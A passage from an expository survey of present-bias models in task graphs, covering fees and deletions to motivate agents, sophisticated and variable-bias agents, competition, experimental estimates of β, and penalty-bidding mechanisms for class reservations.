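This is true more generally. Albers and Kraft take the route an agent follows under any working set of fees, then work backwards from the goal, setting a fee for each exit just high enough to make staying on the route look better. If the agent believes the fees will be enforced, she follows the route without paying any of them, and the reward needs to be only negligibly higher than before.

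Fees can reduce the necessary reward to as little as β times what prohibitions require. With prohibitions, a designer can delete everything except the cheapest route, which costs d, and offer a reward of d/β, because the agent never perceives a cost above d on that route. Fees cannot make any route cheaper, so she perceives a cost of at least βd even if she discounts the whole route. She also discounts the reward by β, so it must be at least d.

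Albers and Kraft use an example of procrastination to show that fees can come arbitrarily close to this limit. The agent has β = 1/2 and can follow a main route of 1,600 steps that cost 0.005 each. From every node on this route she can also pay a fee of 0.1 to enter a shortcut, where a single piece of work costing 2 leads to the goal. Entering now has a perceived cost of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while taking one more small step and then entering seems to cost about 1.06. She therefore always plans to enter the shortcut from the next node, and ends up walking the entire main route. A reward of 2.2 keeps her going, whereas a designer limited to prohibitions would have to offer 4.

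Albers and Kraft call the fees more efficient, but only the designer benefits. The 1,600 steps cost the agent 8 in total, so she ends up 5.8 worse off than if she had never started. With the reward of 4, she could have taken the shortcut and gained 2. A motivating design is defined as one that gets the agent to the goal, even if she ends up worse off.

Good fees are also easier to compute than good deletions. Albers and Kraft give a fast method for setting fees that require at most twice the lowest possible reward, however large the graph. It first finds the route whose highest perceived cost is lowest. Since fees only raise costs, that highest cost divided by β is a lower limit on the reward. The method then blocks most other edges with prohibitive fees, but leaves open the cheapest way to the goal from each node. Where such a way leaves the chosen route, the fee equals the cost of the most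 expensive step before the two meet again. Either this fee keeps the agent on the route, or she pays it and meets nothing on the detour that looks worse than what she has already accepted. The fees at most double the cost of any cheapest way to the goal, so twice the minimum reward is enough.

Finding the best fees exactly is still NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a reward within a factor of 1.08192 of the lowest possible. It remained open how close a fast method can get to the minimum, within the range of 8 to 100 percent above it.

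### When the designer does not know β

A small difference in present bias can completely change what a person does, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, describe two runners with two weeks to train for a race. An easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week. A hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. Finishing it is worth 27 units.

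Suppose one runner has β = 0.49 and the other 0.51. The more biased runner chooses the easy workout both times and finishes the race. The less biased runner starts with the hard workout, intending to do another. In the second week he perceives a cost of 9.51 for a hard workout and 9.16 for an easy one followed by a harder race, so he switches. On race day he faces a cost of 16 for a reward he values at 13.77, so he gives up. A fee of 0.5 for switching would keep him on the hard programme without affecting the other runner.

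One set of fees thus serves both, but a larger group may need a compromise. Albers and Kraft measure the resulting loss by the "price of uncertainty". This is the lowest reward that can motivate everyone in the group under a single set of fees, divided by the reward the most demanding member would need if the designer knew each person's β and could tailor the fees. They prove that this ratio never exceeds 2, whatever the task and however widely the biases vary. The proof adapts their earlier method for computing fees, using the smallest β in the group.

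The largest ratio they could construct is close to 1.1. In that example, a severely biased person starts only because a later shortcut makes the task look bearable. Someone with β = 1/2 would take the shortcut and then quit, so the designer must charge for it. The charge makes the task look less bearable to the severely biased person, and only a larger reward can make up for that.

These results concern the size of the reward, and the designer still needs to know the range of biases and every cost in the graph. The designer can learn more by letting people reveal this information themselves, as in a scheme for exercise classes in which they bid on their own no-show penalties.

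Another approach is to divide the work differently. Kleinberg and Oren consider a single task and a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task takes 12 units of effort and the reward is worth 16, only people with β of at least 3/4 will do it in one go, which is a quarter of the population. Suppose the task is split into a first part that takes 4 units and a second that takes 8. People do the first part if 4 + 8β is at most 16β, and the second if 8 is at most 16β. Both conditions hold when β is at least 1/2, so half the population finishes. With the best division into k parts, the fraction who finish is (1 − c/r)^(1/k), where c is the total effort and r is the reward. For three parts in this example, that is 63 percent. Everyone who completes the first part also completes the rest, so no effort is wasted. The formula assumes that biases are evenly spread and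 that the designer can divide the work freely.

### Getting particular tasks done

An employer or a teacher often cares how someone reaches a goal as well as whether they do. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctoral student with β = 1/3 and a reward of 24, which looks like 8 to her. Every route starts with a project that takes 6 units of effort. She can then do three projects of 2 units each, or a 1-unit project followed by either another 6-unit project or two projects of 3 and 7 units. Her supervisor particularly wants her to do the second 6-unit project.

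Left alone, she starts out planning to do the three small projects, then switches twice, the second time to the pair costing 3 and 7. Her total cost is 17, and the supervisor's favourite project remains undone. If he offered only the route he wants, she would perceive a cost of 8⅓ and never start. He should instead remove only the project costing 3. She then starts with the three small projects in mind, switches to his preferred route after the first, and finishes at a total cost of 13, which is better for her too. The design leaves no margin for error, because the plan that gets her started has a perceived cost of exactly 8, the most she will accept. If the first project cost 6.1, she would not begin.

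Belova and colleagues ask whether a designer can achieve this with at most k deletions. The problem is NP-hard even when no route has more than eight steps, and also when every edge but one has the same cost. It becomes manageable if routes are short and few deletions are allowed. A computer can simulate the agent and list the edges she uses or plans to use. If no route has more than m steps, there are at most m² of these edges. Any successful set of deletions must include one of them, because otherwise she would behave as before. The computer deletes each in turn and repeats the process. With eight steps and two deletions, this takes roughly 4,000 simulations at most, however many edges the graph has.

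Projects with few alternative routes are also manageable. The measure is the smallest number of edges whose removal leaves no loops in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Where there are no loops, the agent has no real choices, so a computer can merge long forced stretches into single steps. If the number is 5, a project with 1,000 nodes shrinks to an equivalent one with at most 43.

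The designer may also add options. In an example from *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, an engineer is building an AI system for analysing documents, and his team leader wants him to evaluate it thoroughly. If she removes the shortcut he would have taken, he chooses another route that avoids the evaluation, so she also adds a low-effort link from that second route to the evaluation. He sets out on the second route as planned, but once he is on it, the link looks like the better choice.

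That work, from January 2026, looks for the smallest sufficient number of additions and deletions. Its main result concerns treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. When a project has low treewidth, a computer can divide the graph at small groups of nodes and treat the parts almost separately. It must consider every possible remaining cost to the goal for each node in these groups, so the method is fast only if there are few possible totals. For example, if routes have at most 20 steps and each step costs a whole number up to 10, there are at most 201 possible totals.

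The problem is NP-hard even at treewidth 2, so low treewidth alone does not make it tractable. In a tree, the agent has only one route, so there is nothing to design. The proof uses a project in which the agent does the required task only if the lowest-cost version of another route has exactly the right cost. If it costs more, she never heads that way, and if it costs less, she takes it and misses the task. The designer must therefore pick one number from each of several lists so that they add up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem.

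Fast methods also exist when a small, fixed number of nodes touches every edge, or when removing a small, fixed number of nodes would leave no loops. Their running time rises steeply with that number. It is still unknown whether low treewidth and short routes are enough to make a project manageable, even if its steps have many distinct costs.

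## Agents who foresee their bias, whose bias varies, or who compete

The exponential losses described so far arise for an agent who is naive, has the same β every day and works alone. Researchers have dropped each assumption in turn. The losses often shrink, sometimes dramatically, but in some tasks an agent who is more aware of her bias does worse.

### Planning backwards from the goal

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, put a sophisticated agent, who foresees her own bias, on a task graph. She first works out what she would do at the nodes nearest the goal, then at the nodes before those, and so on back to the start. Let C(w) be the true cost of the route she would really follow from node w. At node v she picks the w that minimises

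c(v, w) + β·C(w)

The naive agent's rule is the same, except that it has d(w), the cost of the cheapest route, in place of C(w).

One of their graphs could describe a tax return. A person can hire an accountant, which takes 3 units of effort now and 2 later. Or she can collect her papers herself, which takes 1 unit now. The next day she can then either complete the return, which takes 5 units, or leave it, which takes no effort that day but 49 units afterwards.

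Suppose her bias is extreme, with β = 1/10. If she is naive, hiring the accountant feels like 3.2 and doing it herself feels like 1.5, so she collects the papers. The next day, completing the return feels like 5 and leaving it feels like 4.9, so she leaves it, for a total cost of 50. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, and collecting the papers feels like 1 + 4.9 = 5.9. She therefore hires the accountant, for a total cost of 5, the lowest possible.

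| β | Naive agent pays | Sophisticated agent pays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 50 | 5 |

The sophisticated agent does better with a severe bias (β = 1/10) than with a milder one (β = 1/2). With the milder bias, she can trust herself to complete the return the next day, so she takes the slightly more expensive route. With the severe bias, she can't trust herself to do that, so she hires help.

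Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost ratio never exceeds 1/β, however large the graph. The proof also works backwards from the goal. Suppose the bound holds at every later node, and let w be the next node on the cheapest route from v. Then C(w) is at most d(w)/β, so stepping to w has a perceived cost of at most c(v, w) + d(w), which equals d(v). The step she chooses has a perceived cost no higher than that. Since her perceived cost is never less than β times the true cost, her true cost from v is at most d(v)/β. A naive agent's plan also has a perceived cost of at most d(v), but she doesn't carry it out, and each change of plan can multiply the remaining cost again.

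Foresight does not remove the bias itself. If a job takes 1 unit of effort today or 1.99 tomorrow, an agent with β = 1/2 puts it off even if she knows exactly what will happen. A sophisticated agent can also end up worse off than a naive one. Suppose, again with β = 1/2, that one route takes 100 units now and 1 tomorrow, but that when tomorrow comes the agent can and will swap the 1 for 1.9 a day later. Another route takes nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent doesn't foresee the swap, so the first route feels like 100.5 and the second like 100.9. She takes the first and spends 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees the swap, so the first route feels like 100.95. She takes the second and spends almost twice as much effort.

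### Optimists and pessimists

The bound of 1/β depends on her predicting her own bias correctly or expecting it to be worse than it is. If she is optimistic, meaning that the bias she expects to have, β̂, is above her actual β, her losses can again be exponential, even if she is only slightly wrong.

Suppose that in the earlier fan, where waiting is free, the cost of finishing now grows by a factor of 1.8 at each node. An agent has β = 1/2 but believes her future β will be β̂ = 0.6. Finishing one step later always feels 0.9 times as costly as finishing now, so she waits. She expects to finish at the next node, because with β = 0.6 a further delay would feel 1.08 times as costly as finishing. She makes this mistake ten times in a row, and her total cost is about 357 times the minimum. A sophisticated agent with the same β would finish at the start.

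A pessimist, whose β̂ is below β, has a cost ratio of at most 1/β̂. If her β is 1/2 and she believes it is 0.4, her cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum. From every node, she does at least as well as she expects to, and she expects to behave like a sophisticated agent with β = 0.4. People who want to protect themselves against procrastination should therefore slightly overestimate their bias, at least where costs are concerned.

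### Rewards that are too large

A sophisticated agent who is free to give up never quits halfway, because she would not start a task she knew she would abandon. A reward of d/β, where d is the lowest total cost of any route, is always enough to make her finish.

Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 faces a task whose first stage takes 3 units of effort. She can then finish with another 3 units, or postpone the rest, which takes no effort that day and 5 units the day after.

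| Reward | Perceived reward | Would she do the postponed work? | Perceived cost at the start | Result |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | No, it costs 5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | Finishes at a true cost of 6 |
| 10 | 5 | Yes | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | Never starts |
| 11 | 5.5 | Yes | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | Finishes at a true cost of 8 |

A reward of 9 works because it is too small to make the postponed work worth doing, so she isn't tempted to postpone. Raising it to 10 brings the temptation back. At 11 she finishes after all, but she does 2 more units of work than at 9, which offsets the 2 extra units of reward. In other graphs, the rewards that work form exponentially many separate ranges, so a designer can't find the smallest one by binary search. Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether any fast method exists.

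Finding the right options to delete is easier for a sophisticated agent than for a naive one, because options she knows she won't take don't influence her. If she finishes in some part of the graph, she also finishes when only her route remains. A computer can find such a route quickly by working back from the goal and keeping, at each node, the step with the lowest true cost among those she would accept. But a designer can no longer use a false plan to get her started. The student who enrolled on a five-day course only because of a plan he later dropped would not have enrolled if he had been sophisticated, and would have missed a true gain of 11.

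### Pleasures, and ways to bind oneself

When a person collects rewards rather than incurring costs, the comparison reverses, as it did with the cinema coupon. Suppose a reward is worth 1 today and grows by a factor of 1.9 at each of ten steps, reaching about 613, and β = 1/2. One step before the end, waiting feels 0.95 times as good as taking the reward, so any agent with this bias would take it. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so two steps before the end she compares taking the reward with waiting just one step, and takes it. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so she takes 1 on the first day. A naive agent expects to wait until the end, but stops one step early and collects about 323. In general, a naive agent gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent's share can be exponentially small.

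She can avoid this outcome with a commitment device. In this example, she only needs to remove the option of taking the reward one step before the end. Two steps before the end, she then compares taking the reward now with waiting for one 3.61 times as large, which feels 1.8 times as good. She waits, as she does at every earlier step for the same reason, and collects the full 613.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove guarantees for every graph. For any k above 2, deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the edges ensures that the agent collects at least 1/nᵏ of the best possible reward, provided that n, the number of nodes, exceeds 1/β. This is far better than an exponentially small share but still poor: with 100 nodes and half the edges deleted, the guarantee is one part in 100 million. Adding shortcuts that carry no reward themselves but lead directly to later nodes guarantees much more, a fraction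 β/n, which is 1 in 200 for the same graph when β is 1/2. Paying in advance to increase a later reward would also work in the example, but in some graphs it leaves the loss exponential.

### A bias that changes from day to day

In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) keep the agent naive but let her bias vary. They measure her bias by b = 1/β, the factor by which she inflates today's costs, and draw b independently each day from a fixed distribution.

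In one of their examples, a student has homework that takes 1 unit of effort on the first day and twice as much each day after that, because he forgets the lecture. Each day he has a one-third chance of being unbiased (b = 1) and a two-thirds chance of having b = 3. He does the work on the first unbiased day. If he has eleven days, he has a 56 percent chance of finishing within the first two, with at most 2 units of effort. But he has a 1.7 percent chance of reaching the last day, when the work takes 1,024 units, and this raises his average to about 34.5. A student with b = 3 every day would always need 1,024 units. With variable bias, the average effort still grows exponentially with the number of days, although most students who behave like this would never notice a problem.

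To find the worst task for a given distribution, Gravin and colleagues turned the question into one about selling. Suppose the cheapest route from the agent's node costs 1. Each option costs some amount w today and leaves a remaining cost of p. She minimises bw + p, which amounts to maximising

b(1 − w) − p

A buyer would maximise the same expression if he valued an item at b and could pay p for a probability 1 − w of receiving it. The item here is relief from today's work, and its price is the work that remains tomorrow. The task that causes the most procrastination therefore corresponds to a seller's best menu of prices and probabilities. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that a seller facing one such buyer cannot do better than a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The worst task therefore gives the agent just two options each day, to do everything now or to do nothing and face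 more work tomorrow. This is the fan that Kleinberg and Oren had reached by a different argument from Gravin and colleagues.

How bad it gets depends on z, the largest value that b times the probability of a bias above b can take. For the seller, z is the highest revenue he can expect. Over n days, the expected cost ratio is at most

1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹

If z is below 1, this never exceeds 1/(1 − z), however long the task. At z = 1 it is at most n, and above 1 the worst case is exponential. For example, if b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, z is 1.125. If b comes from a bell curve with mean and standard deviation 1, with all values below 1 raised to 1, z is about 0.507 and the agent's expected total is at most 2.03 times the minimum.

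The average bias therefore predicts losses poorly. Someone with b = 1.2 every day has z = 1.2 and can suffer exponential losses. Someone with b = 1 on half of all days and 1.4 on the others has the same average bias, but z is 0.7 and the ratio stays below 3.4. Rare but extreme lapses are still dangerous. In another example, the agent is unbiased on half of all days, but b is 100 on one day in twenty, which makes z equal to 5.

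Good days help most when delay does not make the task harder. Suppose a skier can buy skis for 1 or rent them for 0.2 a weekend over a season of thirty weekends. With b = 3 throughout, she rents every time and pays 6. If her bias varies like the student's, she buys on the first unbiased weekend, after two rentals on average, and pays about 1.4. Gravin and colleagues prove that a constant bound holds for all tasks in which no step increases the remaining cost, as long as days with little or no bias are common enough. This result is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes independent draws, and a person having a bad month may wait a long time for a good day.

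### Racing for a prize

A rival, like an unbiased day, might give the agent a reason to act now. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) models two naive agents with the same bias who start on the same task graph. Every edge takes one unit of time. The first to reach the goal wins a prize r, and they split it if they tie. Saraf and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, pairs of choices in which neither agent wants to change course given what the other does.

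In a fan where the cost of finishing grows by a factor μ at each node, a prize of 2(1/β − μ) is enough for an equilibrium in which both agents finish immediately. With β = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, that prize is 1. If an agent's rival finishes immediately, she gets half the prize by doing the same and nothing by waiting. The half-prize lowers her perceived cost of finishing now from 1 to 0.75, which equals her perceived cost of waiting. With a prize just above 1, she finishes immediately at a cost of 1, whereas without a rival she would have waited ten steps and finished at a cost of almost 58.

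More generally, if one route is both the cheapest and strictly the quickest, a prize of 2/β times the cost of its most expensive step supports an equilibrium in which both agents follow it. Such a prize can be much smaller than the total of rewards for single steps. In one graph, each step costs 1, but the agent can avoid it by taking a detour that costs nothing now and 2 later. If β = 1/3 and there are 100 steps, a designer who rewards single steps would have to pay 1 for each, or 100 per person, while a single prize of 2 is enough. The prize can be smaller because the agent risks losing it at every step, whereas a step's reward stops motivating her once she has collected it.

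The fan also has a second equilibrium, in which both agents wait until the end. If her rival is going to be late, an agent can also be late without losing anything. In the example, this remains an equilibrium for prizes up to about 38, and that limit grows exponentially with the length of the fan. The theorem guarantees that good behaviour is stable once it exists, but does not show how two procrastinators would reach it. Each agent must also correctly predict when the other will finish, although she cannot predict when she will finish herself.

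Raising the prize can also backfire. Saraf and colleagues describe a race between agents with β = 1/10 in which an agent stays on the intended route when the prize is 1. When the prize is 300, she heads for a shortcut whose last step costs 100. Once she reaches that step, it feels as bad as a future cost of 1,000, so she takes a slower route and loses.

Adding competitors changes little, because the prize must grow with their number to keep each person's share the same. Uncertainty about their biases matters more. For one distribution with many severely biased people, a prize of 20 gives each of two competitors a 90 percent chance of finishing a fan at once. A competitor who doesn't finish at once waits until the end, which raises the average cost to about 6.7 in a fan with ten steps and μ = 1.5.

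### How biased people are, and how much they know

Determining which of these agents people resemble requires estimates of both β and β̂. Many early experiments asked people to choose between sums of money on different dates. But someone who can borrow or save need not spend money on the day she receives it, so her choice may reflect the interest rates she faces much more than her impatience. Choices about when to work are less prone to this problem because work is harder to shift between dates.

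Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore measured present bias for both work and money. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris, for a bonus of 100 dollars at the end. In the first week they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at various rates of exchange, and in week 2 they divided them again. One of these choices, picked at random, determined the work they had to do. The 80 students in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in the first week, but only 24.1 when week 2 arrived. This implies a β of about 0.89 for effort. In similar choices about cash, β was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the estimate included. A student's bias for money did not predict her bias for work, and 29 percent of students had the opposite bias, shifting work towards the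 present.

This procedure may understate the bias, because each choice had only a chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was both certain and immediate.

Measuring how well people foresee their own bias requires recording their predictions as well as their choices. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, offered 100 participants various wages for transcription work over seven weeks and compared their predicted choices with their actual ones. Participants wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83. According to the working-paper version, they understood only 9 to 18 percent of their bias. With a β of 0.83, that means a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98.

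Cerrone (2026) reports much greater awareness. In a three-day online experiment, participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the present than for the future, and predicted a gap of 10 percent. Cerrone estimated the biases for money and effort separately, whereas Augenblick and Rabin assumed they were equal. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because applying the same assumption to Cerrone's data makes participants look even more aware. People may find it easier to predict their behaviour a day or two ahead than further into the future.

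Both studies suggest that the average person is an optimist, mildly biased and at least partly unaware of it. For β = 0.83, the theory then allows a cost ratio of up to about 6.4 in a task with ten chances to delay, while a fully sophisticated person's ratio would stay below 1.21. The difference between the two results of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore matters even for ordinary people, and the reassuring one does not apply to them. We can't tell from these averages whether the more hopeful results of Gravin and colleagues apply, because that depends on how much one person's bias varies from day to day.

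Willingness to restrict one's own later choices is another sign of awareness. In week 4, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger let their students decide whether their advance choices or their later ones would have a 90 percent chance of counting. When this was free, 59 percent committed to their advance choices. A completely naive person would be indifferent, so some may have picked at random. But those who committed had earlier cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others, and random picking would not produce that difference.

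When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 percent of students declined it. This is weak evidence that they saw little need for it, because the stakes were tiny. A task took less than a minute, so commitment protected the average student only against moving about two minutes of work to the following week, and even a fully sophisticated person might refuse to pay 25 cents for that. Augenblick and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the prices.

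Optimism is a rival explanation for low take-up. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Gibson tested how people respond to information about their past choices. The results reject the idea that present bias alone makes people depart from their plans, and are consistent with optimism. Someone who is too optimistic about future work sees no reason to buy a restriction, whatever her β, and may gain more from seeing a record of her past choices.

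## Reserving an exercise class: bidding on one's own penalty

Someone who overestimates her future willpower rarely pays for a commitment device, but she may accept one to get something she wants, such as a place in a popular exercise class. *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to design a reservation system in which members compete for places by bidding the penalty they would pay if they failed to show up.

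Turnstyle, a fitness company in the Boston area, used to let customers reserve classes several days ahead, first come, first served. Its first cycling studio averaged 40 to 50 no-shows and late cancellations a day. Organisers of free events report no-show rates of up to 50 percent, and studies of outpatient clinics have found rates between 23 and 34 percent. Turnstyle eventually began charging 20 dollars for a missed class. Such a fee is hard to set because a low one changes nothing and a high one keeps people from booking at all.

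### The decision on the day

When a member books, she knows roughly how much a class will benefit her later, but not how much effort it will take on the day. She may be tired or busy, or unable to come at all. Let w be the later benefit, c the cost on the day and z the penalty for staying away. On the day, she goes if

c ≤ βw + z

The penalty counts in full because she pays it at once, while her bias shrinks the benefit. Without bias or a penalty, she would go whenever c is at most w. A penalty of (1 − β)w would therefore exactly cancel her bias, but the studio knows neither β nor w.

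Suppose Dana has β = 1/2 and gains 16 from a class. There is an 80 percent chance that she is able to come, in which case going costs her 10. When she books, the benefit and the cost are both in the future, so she wants to go. On the day, the benefit feels like 8 and the cost is still 10, so she stays at home unless the penalty is at least 2. A booking fee would not help, because she would pay it whether or not she went.

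### Penalty bidding without bias

Ma, Meir and colleagues (2016), in *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, had already designed a mechanism for people who are uncertain about the future but have no present bias. In their contingent second-price mechanism, each person bids the highest no-show penalty she would accept. The highest bidder gets the place, and she pays the second-highest bid only if she doesn't use it. With five places, the five highest bidders get them and the sixth-highest bid sets the penalty.

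An unbiased member will either go, and receive whatever going is worth to her that day, or stay away and pay z. She picks the better of the two, so her expected utility is

u(z) = E[max(V, −z)]

where V is the net value of going and E means the average over all the days she might face. This falls steadily as the penalty rises. It eventually drops below zero, provided that having to attend every time, whatever happened, would be worse for her than having no place. Her best bid is the penalty at which u(z) is exactly zero. As in Vickrey's auction, this is a dominant strategy because her own bid never sets the penalty she faces.

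These bids reveal who is reliable. Suppose one member gains 10 from a class but can come only half the time, while another gains 5 and can come 80 percent of the time. In an ordinary second-price auction they would bid 5 and 4, and the less reliable member would win. The highest penalties they would accept for missing the class are 10 and 20, because the second member expects to pay only 20 percent of the time. Penalty bidding therefore gives the second member the place and raises the chance that it is used from 50 to 80 percent.

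But the switch lowers the two members' combined gain from 5 to 4, so it makes sense only if other people also benefit when the place is used. For example, a full class may be more motivating, or a clinic may lose money on an empty slot. Here that outside benefit, W, would have to exceed 3.33 per visit.

A penalty can also make the winner attend more often. In one example from the 2016 paper, a person would gain 40 from going on four days in ten, would lose 10 on another four, and cannot go on the remaining two. Without a penalty, she goes on 40 percent of days. With a penalty of 30, she also goes on the days when she would lose 10, which doubles her attendance. Her own average daily value from going falls from 16 to 12, but if each visit is worth 50 to others, total welfare rises from 36 to 52 a day.

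Ma and colleagues recommend capping the penalty at W, because a higher one could make people attend even when their loss from attending exceeds everyone else's gain. Bidders who accept a penalty of W then compete by offering an upfront payment. For an organiser who cares only about use, the version without a cap is the contingent second-price mechanism. Leaving ties aside, it achieves the highest use of any mechanism in a broad class when people are unbiased. The main conditions are that the mechanism always assigns the place, gives everyone a dominant strategy, leaves nobody worse off on average for taking part and does not run a deficit. Everyone must also agree on which of any two combinations of fee and penalty is worse. An organiser willing to run a deficit could simply auction the place and pay the winner W for turning up.

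### Why a biased bidder has no safe bid

A higher penalty can be better for Dana. Suppose she is sophisticated and knows that with a penalty below 2, she will never go and will always pay. With a penalty z of 2 or more, she goes whenever she can, which gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2z, or 4.8 − 0.2z.

| Penalty | Does she go when she can? | Expected utility | Best she can get with this penalty or a higher one |
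|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | No | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | No | −1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Yes | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In the contingent second-price mechanism, she now has no dominant strategy. If the highest rival bid is 4, she should bid 24, win, and gain 4 on average. If it is 1, bidding 24 would win her a place with a penalty too small to get her to class. She would lose 1 for certain, so she would do better to bid 0. No single bid is best in both cases, so she has to guess how her rivals will bid.

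### Adding a choice of penalty

Ma and colleagues solve this problem by letting the winners raise their own penalties. Their two-bid penalty-bidding mechanism has four steps:

1. Each member bids the highest penalty she would accept as a minimum.
2. The highest bidders get the places, and the highest losing bid becomes the floor.
3. Each winner chooses her own penalty, which can be the floor or any higher amount.
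4. Winners who attend pay nothing, and those who don't attend pay the penalty they chose.

If the highest losing bid is 1, Dana can now set her penalty at 2, go to class whenever she is able, and gain 4.4, so she no longer has reason to fear winning at a low floor.

The proof works with the last column of the table instead of the one before it. Let u(z) be the utility a member expects from a place with penalty z, given how biased she thinks she will be. If the floor is z, she can choose any penalty z′ from z upwards, so a place is worth

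U(z) = max u(z′) over all z′ ≥ z

Raising the floor only takes options away, so U never rises as z increases, even where u does. U also falls without sudden drops, because u only ever jumps upward. It jumps only where a slightly higher penalty gets her to go on days when she would otherwise have stayed at home, and by her own long-run standard those extra visits are worth making. U already includes the gain from such a jump at lower floors, where the higher penalty was also available.

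U is at least zero when there is no floor, because she can always stay at home for free. It is negative when the floor is very high because, as assumed before, having to attend every time would be worse than having no place. So there is a highest floor at which U is zero. A member who bids that amount gets a place at every floor she would be glad to accept and at none she would regret, whatever the others bid. Once she has a place, she pays the penalty she names, so she should name the one she likes best.

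This is a dominant strategy for naive and sophisticated members alike, although the theorem concerns the utility they perceive. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's bias, benefits or schedule, and never runs a deficit because it never pays anyone.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gain with two sophisticated members, one like Dana and another here called Eli. Eli has β = 0.8, gains 10 from a class and can come half the time, at a cost of 6. On the day, the benefit feels like 8, so he doesn't need a penalty to go.

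| | Second-price auction | Two-bid mechanism |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dana's bid | 0 | 24 |
| Eli's bid | 2 | 4 |
| Winner | Eli | Dana |
| No-show penalty | none | 4 |
| Chance that the place is used | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Welfare | 2 | 4.8 |

In the ordinary auction, Dana bids 0 for a place she knows she would never use. With penalties, each member's bid is the net gain from a class multiplied by the odds of being able to come. Dana bids 6 × 4 = 24 and Eli bids 4 × 1 = 4. Dana wins, and her penalty must be at least 4. This is more than the 2 she needs, so she leaves it at 4. She pays it one time in five, or 0.8 on average, which leaves her an expected gain of 4.

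A studio that offers different classes could use an extended version. Members state what they would accept for each class, and the organiser computes the lowest floors at which no class has more takers than places. Winners can then raise their penalties as before. The 2016 paper generalised the contingent second-price mechanism in the same way, but found that with several different resources it could do worse than an ordinary auction, even for unbiased people.

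### What the simulations measure

To test the mechanism in larger groups, Ma and colleagues simulated five places and between 2 and 30 members, averaging over 100,000 random groups of each size. They drew each member's average cost of going at random between 0 and 20, her later benefit between 0 and that average, and her β between 0 and 1. Her cost on a particular day followed an exponential distribution, so low costs were the most common but very high ones were possible. They compared the mechanism with an ordinary auction in which the five winners pay the sixth-highest bid, and with first-come-first-served booking at fixed penalties of 0, 2.5 and 5.

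When members are naive and places are scarce, the two-bid mechanism produces higher welfare than the auction and much higher use. The auction does better with sophisticated members than with naive ones, because those who know they will stay at home bid little, but the two-bid mechanism still produces higher welfare and use. With unbiased members, the auction gives the highest possible welfare. The two-bid mechanism falls slightly short because its penalties push people to attend on days when they would be better off at home, though use is still higher than in the auction.

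Each fixed penalty worked well only for some group sizes. A low one was adequate in small groups but did worse as competition grew. A penalty of 5 beat the auction in large groups but left places empty in small ones because too few people would accept it. The two-bid mechanism adjusts by itself because more competition raises the floor. If there are no more members than places, the floor is zero.

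Another set of simulations, with a million random groups of 30, showed who gains. The members' values of β ran in equal steps from 1/30 to 1. Naive members all bid as if they were unbiased, so they were equally likely to get a place, but in the auction the most biased seldom used theirs. The two-bid mechanism substantially raised the welfare of the more biased members and slightly lowered that of the least biased. Among sophisticated members, the most biased got almost nothing from the auction, because they bid too little to win. They did much better with penalties, though still not as well as the others.

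When everyone had β = 1/2, members who knew more about their bias bid less than naive members, so they won fewer places and created less welfare. Even so, their utility after payments was slightly higher.

That difference between welfare and utility also matters for the other results. For a sophisticated member from these simulations with an average cost of 10, a later benefit of 8 and β = 1/2, the paper's formulas give the following averages.

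| Penalty | Chance that she goes | Welfare | Penalty paid on average | Her own gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33% | 2.02 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 55% | 2.49 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| 6.99 | 67% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0 |

A penalty of 4 cancels her bias and maximizes welfare, but she loses two-thirds of her own gain because she still stays at home 45 percent of the time and pays the penalty. Higher welfare for biased members therefore does not mean that the penalties leave them better off, or that they would prefer the auction, whose winners also pay.

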